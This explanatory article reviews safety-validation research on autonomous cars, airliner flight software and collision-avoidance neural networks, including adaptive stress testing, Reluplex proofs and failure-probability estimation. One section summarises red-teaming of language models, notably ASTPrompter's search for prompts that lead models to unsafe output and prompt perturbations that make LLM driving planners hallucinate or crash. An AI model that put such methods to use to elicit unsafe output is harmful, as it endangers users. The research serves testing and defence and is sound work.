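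At each step, the search set six numbers for each pedestrian: two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. The reward replaced log-probability with −log(1 + M), where M measures how far a disturbance is from its expected value, allowing for how much each quantity normally varies. If a run ended without a collision, the reward subtracted 10,000 points plus 1,000 times the final distance between the car and the pedestrian.

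Koren compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose disturbances based on the relative positions and speeds of the car and pedestrians. A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Scenario | Tree search, simulator steps | Tree search, reward | Deep learning, simulator steps | Deep learning, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's center | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
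| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's center | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep learning found a more likely collision than tree search every time, partly because one seed sets all the random numbers in a step, so tree search can't change a pedestrian's path without also adding small sensor errors. Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree search rewards without those errors. The rewards improved to −71, −15 and −104, but were still worse than deep learning's.

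The claim about speed is weaker. The paper reports that deep learning needed less than 1% of the computation tree search did, but in the second scenario the figure is about 43%. The authors also multiplied tree search's average over 100 runs by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. Compared with a single tree search run, deep learning used about 16% as many steps in the first scenario and 6% in the third, but 43 times as many in the second.

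### Collisions the car could have avoided

In the first and third scenarios, the search made a pedestrian walk into the path of the car. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for these collisions, so the car's designer had nothing to fix. In the second scenario, the pedestrian walked almost normally, and the car reacted too late because it had ignored the person on the curb. The remedy was to make the car monitor the area beyond the edge of the road.

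The search can't distinguish these cases if every collision counts as a failure. Corso addressed this with reward augmentation, which adds information to the reward to steer the search toward failures the vehicle could have avoided. The designer must then supply a rule for deciding what was avoidable, and the result depends on that rule as well as on the probabilities. The search may also return a less likely collision that is easier to learn from instead of the most likely one.

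The probabilities in the crosswalk study are somewhat doubtful, because its simulated pedestrians hold their course on average whether or not a car is coming, and the researchers set by hand how much they deviate from it. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) acknowledge that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene, and that the search can get stuck on a failure that is the most likely of its kind but not the most likely overall.

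### Harder searches and cheaper simulators

Koren's Stanford thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* (2021), dealt with the amount of computation needed to search for failures. A neural network that retained information from earlier steps learned to find failures from many slightly different starting positions, so engineers would not have to repeat the search for each one.

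Some systems have no useful miss distance to guide the search. For these, Koren used Go-Explore, an algorithm that had done well on video games with very rare rewards. It saves promising states and returns to them to explore from there. It found failures in problems where both tree search and deep learning had found none. Go-Explore's second phase starts near the end of a known failure and works backwards, learning to improve on it. According to the thesis, this often produced more likely versions of failures, including ones that other algorithms had found.

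Detailed driving simulators are slow, so Koren also developed a method that uses runs in a simpler, faster simulator to reduce the number of detailed runs needed. The thesis presents the AST Toolbox, an open-source Python package that includes all three search methods and templates for connecting a user's own simulator. Corso was among Koren's co-authors on an earlier paper about the toolbox.

### A test with thousands of similar failures

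Moss applied AST to trajectory prediction software that GE Aviation was developing for airliners. The software takes a list of waypoints and winds and computes a path of straight lines and turns. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues looked for turns whose reported length differed from the length implied by their angle and radius.

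The predictor needs a complete flight plan, so the search chose all the waypoints before running the predictor and received its reward only at the end. Moss also changed the reward to favor larger errors as well as more likely ones. Each method had 5,000 runs on flights between San Francisco and Los Angeles.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | Run 61 |
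| Cross-entropy method, which gradually shifts sampling towards failures | 24 | Run 249 |
| Random sampling | 5 | Run 128 |
| Sampling from a database of real routes | 0 | None |

The 4,394 failures include many variations of the same faults, because once the search finds a failure, it keeps making small changes to find a likelier version. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. In another case, two waypoints about 486 feet apart produced a turn that ran about three nautical miles past its intended end. The real routes produced no failures, so the test shows that the software has a fault but not that an airline flight would encounter it. Moss and colleagues say that engineers would need to simulate the full flight management system to judge the effect on a flight.

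### What one likely failure leaves unknown

Lee, Koren, Corso, Moss and Kochenderfer reviewed AST alongside its alternatives in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). The survey distinguishes finding any failure, finding the most likely failure (which AST does) and estimating the probability of failure.

The probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit for any other single failure, but not for all failures combined. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million and 1,000 others are each half as likely, the system fails about once in 2,000 runs. When disturbances are continuous, the figure for a single failure is a probability density rather than a probability. Lee and colleagues calculated a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one ACAS X encounter, which can be used to rank it against other encounters but not to tell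 how often it happens.

To estimate the total probability of failure, researchers can simulate dangerous disturbances more often than they really occur, then give the resulting failures less weight. Suppose a gust has a probability of 0.001 but the simulator produces it in 10% of runs. Each failure with a gust then counts as 0.01 of a failure. If 1,000 runs give 50 such failures and no others, the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.01/1,000, or 0.0005. Moss later worked on estimating failure probability with a method called Bayesian safety validation.

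Koren's thesis mentions a proposed standard of one crash per billion miles for automated cars. If crashes happen at a constant rate, engineers using unweighted random sampling would need to simulate about three billion miles without a crash to be 95% confident that a car meets this standard.

Engineers must also decide when they have tested enough. Corso and colleagues describe coverage measures for this, including one based on the largest region of possible disturbances that contains no test. These measures are hard to use on long runs because the number of possible sequences of disturbances is enormous. Measuring coverage of the system's states is easier, but some states may be unreachable, so the score can stay low no matter how long testing continues.

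In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), Corso said that only two of nine available tools did more than look for any failure. He did not think methods that test a whole system at once were enough to justify formal approval. He saw more promise in testing components such as vision separately and using knowledge of their failures to assess the whole system.

### Language models

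Kochenderfer has since begun to apply AST to large language models. Schmidt Sciences, which is funding the project, describes its aim as an automated evaluation framework. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists what appears to be the same project under a title that also mentions classifying failures. In related work at Stanford, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) used AST in *ASTPrompter* to find likely text that leads language models to produce unsafe content, and succeeded more often than earlier methods.

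Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Illinois used AST on language models that make driving decisions. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, they varied the wording of the prompt and the quality of the sensor data in it. Manual changes to either could make the models hallucinate. There were too many combinations to try by hand, so the researchers used tree search to look for ones that made a model very uncertain or led to a crash. Katherine Driggs-Campbell, a co-author, had worked with Koren and Corso on the AST Toolbox.

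### Later careers

Lee received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 with a dissertation on AST. His papers from that period list NASA's Ames Research Center as his affiliation but don't show whether NASA employed him directly. Rankless' publication index *Ritchie Lee* lists papers up to 2022, including one on certifying airborne software and another on collision avoidance for small uncrewed aircraft. His current role is unconfirmed.

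Koren received his Stanford doctorate in 2021, with Lee on his thesis committee. His later positions are unconfirmed.

Corso studied physics at Harvey Mudd College before coming to Stanford, according to Stanford University's *Anthony Corso*. He completed his doctorate in 2021 and stayed as a postdoctoral researcher until 2024. During those three years he was executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, through which GE had supported Moss's flight management study. In October 2026, the center's *Our People* listed Kiana Jafari as executive director and Kochenderfer, Clark Barrett and Grace Gao as co-directors.

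Corso later co-founded Terra AI, where he is chief technology officer. The company develops decision-support tools for clean energy projects and for finding critical minerals. He had worked on similar problems at Stanford, including underground carbon storage, and he remains a visiting scholar at the university.

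## Checking neural networks and estimating risk: Julian, Katz and Moss

Adaptive stress testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. Researchers can sometimes prove that a small neural network never makes a particular kind of error, and a set of networks that Julian trained for ACAS Xu became a standard test of methods for doing this. Julian and Sydney Katz extended such proofs from single decisions to whole encounters. Moss estimated how often systems fail when they are too large or too opaque for such proofs.

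### Replacing a table with neural networks

ACAS Xu can issue turn advisories to a drone's remote pilot. Its advisory table covers seven variables: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Each entry scores five choices: "clear of conflict", and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers had shrunk it by a factor of 180 by dropping states where the scores vary little, but it still exceeded 2 GB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen judged in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) that older certified aircraft computers needed a version under 120 MB.

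They trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. Small errors matter because the two best advisories often score almost the same. If the table gives 10.0 to a left turn and 9.9 to a right turn, an error of 0.2 can reverse the advice. Julian therefore penalized errors more heavily when the network underrated the best advisory or overrated another one. With this penalty, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories 90% to 94% of the time, compared with 72% to 74% under an ordinary squared-error penalty.

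The network needed only 2.4 MB and chose the same advisory as the table in about 98% of states, but it took 50 times as long to run, which is a serious problem when ACAS Xu may have to assess 30 intruders every second. Julian replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one runs for any given state, so this design is 3% faster than the table. Together, the 45 networks use about as much memory as the single network.

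The first set of 45 networks made near collisions more common. Julian and colleagues found two causes. One penalty in the table produced a sudden jump in the scores, which a network fits badly, so they removed the penalty before training and added it back to the network's output. ACAS Xu also adjusts its scores in flight, and the networks had learned to exaggerate the gap between the best advisory's score and the others, which made those adjustments less effective. Training on the adjusted choices reduced this problem. The results below come from 10 million simulated encounters. In a split alert, "clear of conflict" interrupts the alert too early.

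| Version | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First 45 networks | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Final 45 networks | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

In 10 million encounters, the final networks had about 21 fewer near collisions than the table, which is too small a difference to show that they are safer. They matched the table's safety with roughly a thousandth of the storage, but had slightly more reversals.

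### Proving properties with Reluplex

Simulated encounters leave gaps between the states they test, no matter how many are run. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used an early prototype of the 45 networks to try out a method that leaves no gaps. The lead author is Guy Katz, not Sydney Katz, and Julian and Kochenderfer were co-authors.

To prove a property, Reluplex looks for an input that violates it. If it can show that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the region. The search is difficult because the networks have 300 internal nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum x of earlier values and passes on max(0, x), a function called a ReLU. A ReLU is linear as long as x stays on one side of zero, so a solver could treat each combination of signs across the nodes as a separate linear problem, but 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

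Reluplex avoids splitting most nodes into their two cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, by treating a node's input and output as separate variables. These may at first violate the ReLU rule, and the algorithm corrects the violations one at a time. It splits a node only after correcting it five times. It also keeps tightening the range of values each node can take, which often shows which case applies without a split. For example, if a network contains the nodes max(0, x) and max(0, −x) and x lies between 0 and 1, the first node must equal x and the second must equal 0. In practice, splitting about 10% of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

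Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many networks.

| Property | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| No "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead (two properties) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
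| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| When vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" follows | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Four other checks, such as a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers judged the 35 violations acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The single violation in the fifth row was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. The 41 proofs in the first row took about four and a half days of computing. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic and checks for accumulated error, but the researchers acknowledge that this is not a strict guarantee.

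Other researchers adopted the networks and properties as a benchmark. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verification tools every year since 2020. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), its ACAS Xu benchmark tests the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 tests. The original checks took from seconds to days, while the contest allowed 116 seconds per test. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that ACAS Xu was still a regular benchmark two years later, which required votes from at least half the teams. But each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and the largest network in that contest had 138 million, so success on ACAS Xu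 is little evidence of how well a tool would handle large networks.

The contest and work on the algorithm both continue. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest edition, held in Lisbon. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

### From single decisions to whole encounters

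The ten properties concern what a network advises at one moment. An aircraft can still collide if the network gives a series of individually reasonable instructions that cancel each other out, or if the pilot responds late. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, called these properties "only sanity checks" and instead analyzed the closed loop, which is the network and both aircraft together over time.

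Their method divides the possible states into small cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds every advisory the network could give inside it. The method then assumes that any of those advisories could occur anywhere in the cell, works out where the aircraft could be one second later, and marks every cell that overlaps this region as reachable. It repeats this second by second. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no near collision, the aircraft are safe from then on, provided they move as assumed.

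Suppose a cell covers intruders in level flight 200 to 210 feet above an aircraft that is descending at 10 to 12 feet per second. If the network advises a descent and the pilot accelerates downwards at 12.2 feet per second squared, one second later the intruder is 216.1 to 228.1 feet above. With cells 10 feet high, that range overlaps two cells, 210–220 and 220–230, and the method marks all of both as reachable. If the network might also advise a climb somewhere in the original cell, the range 203.9 to 215.9 feet becomes reachable too. The computed reachable set is therefore always at least as large as the true one. This means that a "safe" result is a proof, but a near collision that the method marks as reachable may appear only because the cells are coarse.

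Parts of the ACAS X systems were not public, so Julian built two simplified open-source versions, one with vertical advisories and one with turns. For the vertical version, he assumed an intruder in level flight. The proof held when accelerations differed from their expected values by up to 5 feet per second squared, with a guaranteed vertical separation of 101 feet when the aircraft lost horizontal separation. At 6 feet per second squared, the guaranteed separation fell to 12 feet, and the proof failed.

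Modeling pilot delay revealed a fault that checks of single moments could not detect. If pilots might still be following any advisory from the previous three seconds, near collisions became reachable because the network kept reversing its advice. A pilot told to descend might still be climbing, pass through the intruder's altitude, and then be told to climb. Blocking a second reversal restored the proof.

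The turning version was much less robust. Julian could prove a separation of 1,046 feet if the slower intruder flew straight and the pilot turned at exactly the expected rate, but relaxing these conditions even slightly broke the proof. Retraining the networks to alert more readily allowed the proof to hold when turn rates varied by 0.2 degrees per second. The proof failed again with position errors of up to 5%. It also failed when the intruder was as fast as the aircraft, because the analysis then had to allow for an intruder that could chase the aircraft into a collision.

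### Bounding the probability of a collision

Reachability analysis treats a one-in-a-billion accident in the same way as a likely one. As Julian allowed more varied behavior, some improbable combination of accelerations would eventually cause a near collision, and the method would then give no guarantee at all. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, kept the cells but gave each acceleration a probability. The result is an upper bound on the probability of a near collision from each cell:

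P(c) = max Σ pᵢ × max P(c′)

The first maximum is over the advisories the network might give in cell c. Each pᵢ is the probability of one combination of accelerations, and the second maximum is over the cells c′ that combination could lead to. Cells that contain a near collision have a bound of 1, and the computer works backwards from them, much as it does to calculate the ACAS X table.

As an invented example, suppose the network could advise either a climb or a descent in some cell. The climb has three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells they could lead to have bounds of 0, 0.1 and 0.4, respectively. The climb's bound is (0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.11. If the descent's bound is 0.045, the cell's bound is 0.11, because the method can't rule out the climb.

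Taking the worst case at every step inflates the bound quickly. In a first test with the intruder's vertical speed fixed, the bound 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation was 1, which is useless. Katz then had the computer split cells wherever the possible next cells had very different bounds. This lowered the bound to 0.0305, and a further refinement lowered it to 0.0268.

For the full vertical problem, the bound was 0.0605, which took about ten days to compute on nine processor cores. It applies to the worst starting state at 40 seconds, in which both aircraft are descending fast with the intruder about 660 feet below. It also assumes that pilots respond a second late and accelerate the wrong way 20% of the time. Because of these conditions, the bound doesn't estimate how often aircraft would collide in service, but a 6% ceiling is still far too loose to support certification.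 Early in the work, the method also revealed an error in how the researchers had generated the networks.

### Controllers that take camera images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so neither method can handle camera images directly. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that steers a taxiing Cessna using images from a camera on its wing. Even after shrinking, each image has 128 pixels. Dividing each pixel's range into just two parts would give 2¹²⁸ cells, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and nearly all would contain images that look nothing like a runway.

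To solve this, they trained a second network to draw the runway. This generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as how much of a centerline dash is visible. They trained it on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, using an adversarial method like the one Kuefler and colleagues had used to train simulated drivers. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input produces a single network with only four inputs, which existing tools can verify.

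Katz and Corso divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells. They proved that it stays on the runway from any position there if it starts at a reasonably small angle to the centerline. If that angle is less than 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a region near the center within 16 seconds and stays there.

These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. To see how much that leaves out, the researchers measured the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could make. The measure helped them reject one generator that had failed to learn parts of the centerline. However, it can't detect conditions missing from the training images, all of which showed the same 200-meter stretch of runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work, and the proofs don't cover obstacles on the runway. They also narrowed the range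 of the two extra inputs because the generator produced flawed images at the extremes.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still describes the approach as the state of the art for image-based controllers, and the 2025 verification contest included a benchmark built from the same taxiing network.

### Estimating failure probability with few simulations

When a system is too complex for proof, engineers can estimate its failure probability by sampling operating conditions at random and counting failures. If the true probability is p, the number of runs needed for a relative standard error of r is

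n = (1 − p)/(p × r²)

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million by direct simulation, with a standard error of 10% of that value, requires about 100 million runs, of which around 100 would fail. At one second per run, this would take more than three years.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, reduced the number of runs with a surrogate, a cheap statistical model of where the system fails. They used a Gaussian process, which predicts the chance of failure at untested conditions from results nearby and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Each round adds three simulations:

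- one where the surrogate is most uncertain
- one near the predicted boundary between success and failure
- one drawn from the predicted failure region, favoring conditions that are likely in operation

The first keeps the search from settling on a single group of failures, and the other two improve the estimate where it matters most. After the last round, the computer evaluates the surrogate at 250,000 grid points, which takes far less computation than running the real system. The estimated failure probability is Σ p(x) g(x)/Σ p(x), where p(x) is the likelihood of condition x in operation and g(x) is 1 if the surrogate predicts failure there and 0 otherwise. On three artificial problems with known answers, the estimates were within 1% of those answers after 999 runs.

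Moss then tested a neural network from Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. The network locates the runway in camera images during landing. The test varied only the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and a flight simulator generated each image. The assumed angles centered on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. The network failed to locate the runway in 571 of 999 runs. Moss had deliberately concentrated the runs on failures, so he weighted them by likelihood, which gave an estimated failure probability of 0.0058. Random sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of runs.

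By the formula above, random sampling would need about 17,000 runs to measure a probability of 0.0058 with a 10% standard error. The saving is useful, but the test doesn't show that the method can measure one-in-a-million failures in a real system. The true failure probability of the runway detector is unknown, and the surrogate could miss a small failure region between tested points. The grid also becomes impractical as engineers add variables such as weather or time of day. Moss and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the assumed operating conditions, which they would prefer to learn from flight data.

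They also said the method was supplementing the FAA certification process for Xwing's aircraft, but they reported no FAA decision based on it. Xwing funded the study and employed two of its four authors.

Moss also used learned approximations for planning. His planner *BetaZero* (2023), developed with Corso, Jef Caers and Kochenderfer, searches a tree of future beliefs, guided by two neural networks trained in advance instead of the usual hand-written rules. One network identifies promising actions, and the other estimates how much reward can follow from a belief. Both take summary statistics of the belief as input, which keeps them simple but can discard detail. BetaZero is most useful for long problems in which good rules are hard to write. When good rules already exist, the training may not be worth the effort.

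### The validation textbook, Valgo and later careers

Katz and Moss co-wrote *Algorithms for Validation*, a book that accompanies the Stanford course Validation of Safety-Critical Systems. Katz has been a lecturer for the course, and Moss has been its head teaching assistant. MIT Press published the book in 2025 or 2026; listings differ on the year.

Julian was still a doctoral candidate when the 2018 compression paper appeared. His later positions are unconfirmed.

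Katz earned her Stanford doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics with a thesis on safe machine learning, then stayed as a postdoctoral researcher. She has also worked at Reliable Robotics, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and NASA. Moss spent seven years at Lincoln Laboratory on the core ACAS X team before coming to Stanford, and has worked at Xwing and NASA's Ames Research Center. He completed a master's degree in 2021 and a doctorate in computer science in 2025, with a doctoral thesis that combined BetaZero and Bayesian safety validation.

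In 2025 Katz and Moss founded Valgo with Jon Qian, an actuary and former insurance executive. Moss is chief executive and Katz is chief technology officer. The start-up investor Y Combinator took Valgo into its Winter 2026 program and lists three people on the team in an undated profile. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but autonomous trucks and robots have almost no claims history. Valgo says it simulates their routes, tasks and surroundings to estimate the losses an insurer should expect.

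The profile names no customers and does not compare Valgo's estimates with actual losses. An insurer would need that comparison because the estimates depend on assumed operating conditions, as Moss's runway figure did, and on the cost assigned to each kind of accident.
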